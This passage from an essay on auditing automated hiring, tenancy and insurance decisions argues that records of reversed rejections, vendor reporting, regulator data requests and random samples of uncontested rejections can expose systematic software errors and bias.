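Suppose the employer's reviewers record why they reversed each of the 30 rejections, and in 18 cases the reason is that the software missed a page of a two-column résumé. If those 30 cases are typical of the 600 mistakes, about 360 applicants lost an interview for that reason. The employer can search all 3,000 applications for that format, repair the software and reconsider the people affected. This could correct about 342 more mistakes, reducing the number uncorrected from 570 to 228. The ban on AI help applies to the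 review, so it probably does not stop the employer from using software to find the other résumés.

A careful review is worth more when its findings can be used to correct many decisions. Citron pointed out in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit grows as officials correct more of the decisions made with it. It would make little sense for a landlord to spend $5,000 investigating why the software refused one tenant, but the same investigation would be well worth the money if it explained 300 refusals.

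A small employer may have only one or two reversals a year, too few to show a pattern. Its vendor could see one if all the vendor's customers reported their reversals. These reports would also have a legal effect, because developers must disclose known limitations, and a vendor that had received forty complaints about missing pages could hardly claim not to know about the problem. Employers could agree in their vendor contracts to share this information without applicants' personal details.

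Appeal results can reveal a wider problem only if somebody examines them. Michigan was losing most of its fraud appeals, yet the state took until August 2017 to finish reviewing the cases that nobody had appealed. According to KFF, the federal government collects data on denials in marketplace plans but has not used it to oversee insurers. The newer figures on advance approval are also limited, because insurers need not publish the number of appeals or the reasons for their decisions. A reversal rate of 50% could mean one successful appeal out of two or 5,000 out of 10,000.

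Colorado's attorney general could avoid that problem by asking large deployers how many people they turned down, how many asked for review, how many decisions changed, and why. The files that deployers must keep for three years should contain much of this information. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, go further and call for ways for groups to contest AI systems, including collective use of the rights that individuals already have. A tenants' association in Denver, for example, could already help fifty members request reviews from the same landlord and then compare the answers.

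Reversals are still a biased sample of the software's mistakes, because they include few that hurt people who rarely appeal, such as those who never received the notice or cannot read it. A low reversal rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are not trying. An employer can find out which by having its reviewers examine a random 100 of the rejections that nobody contested. In the example, about 20 of those would be wrong, and reviewers who catch half the errors would find ten after 25 hours of work. That would be enough to show that many people who did not complain were also wrongly rejected.

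To find out whether the software rejects too many women, the employer has to count how many men and how many women it turned down. The reversals and the random sample would not show this, because each woman's file still contains an ordinary reason for rejection.
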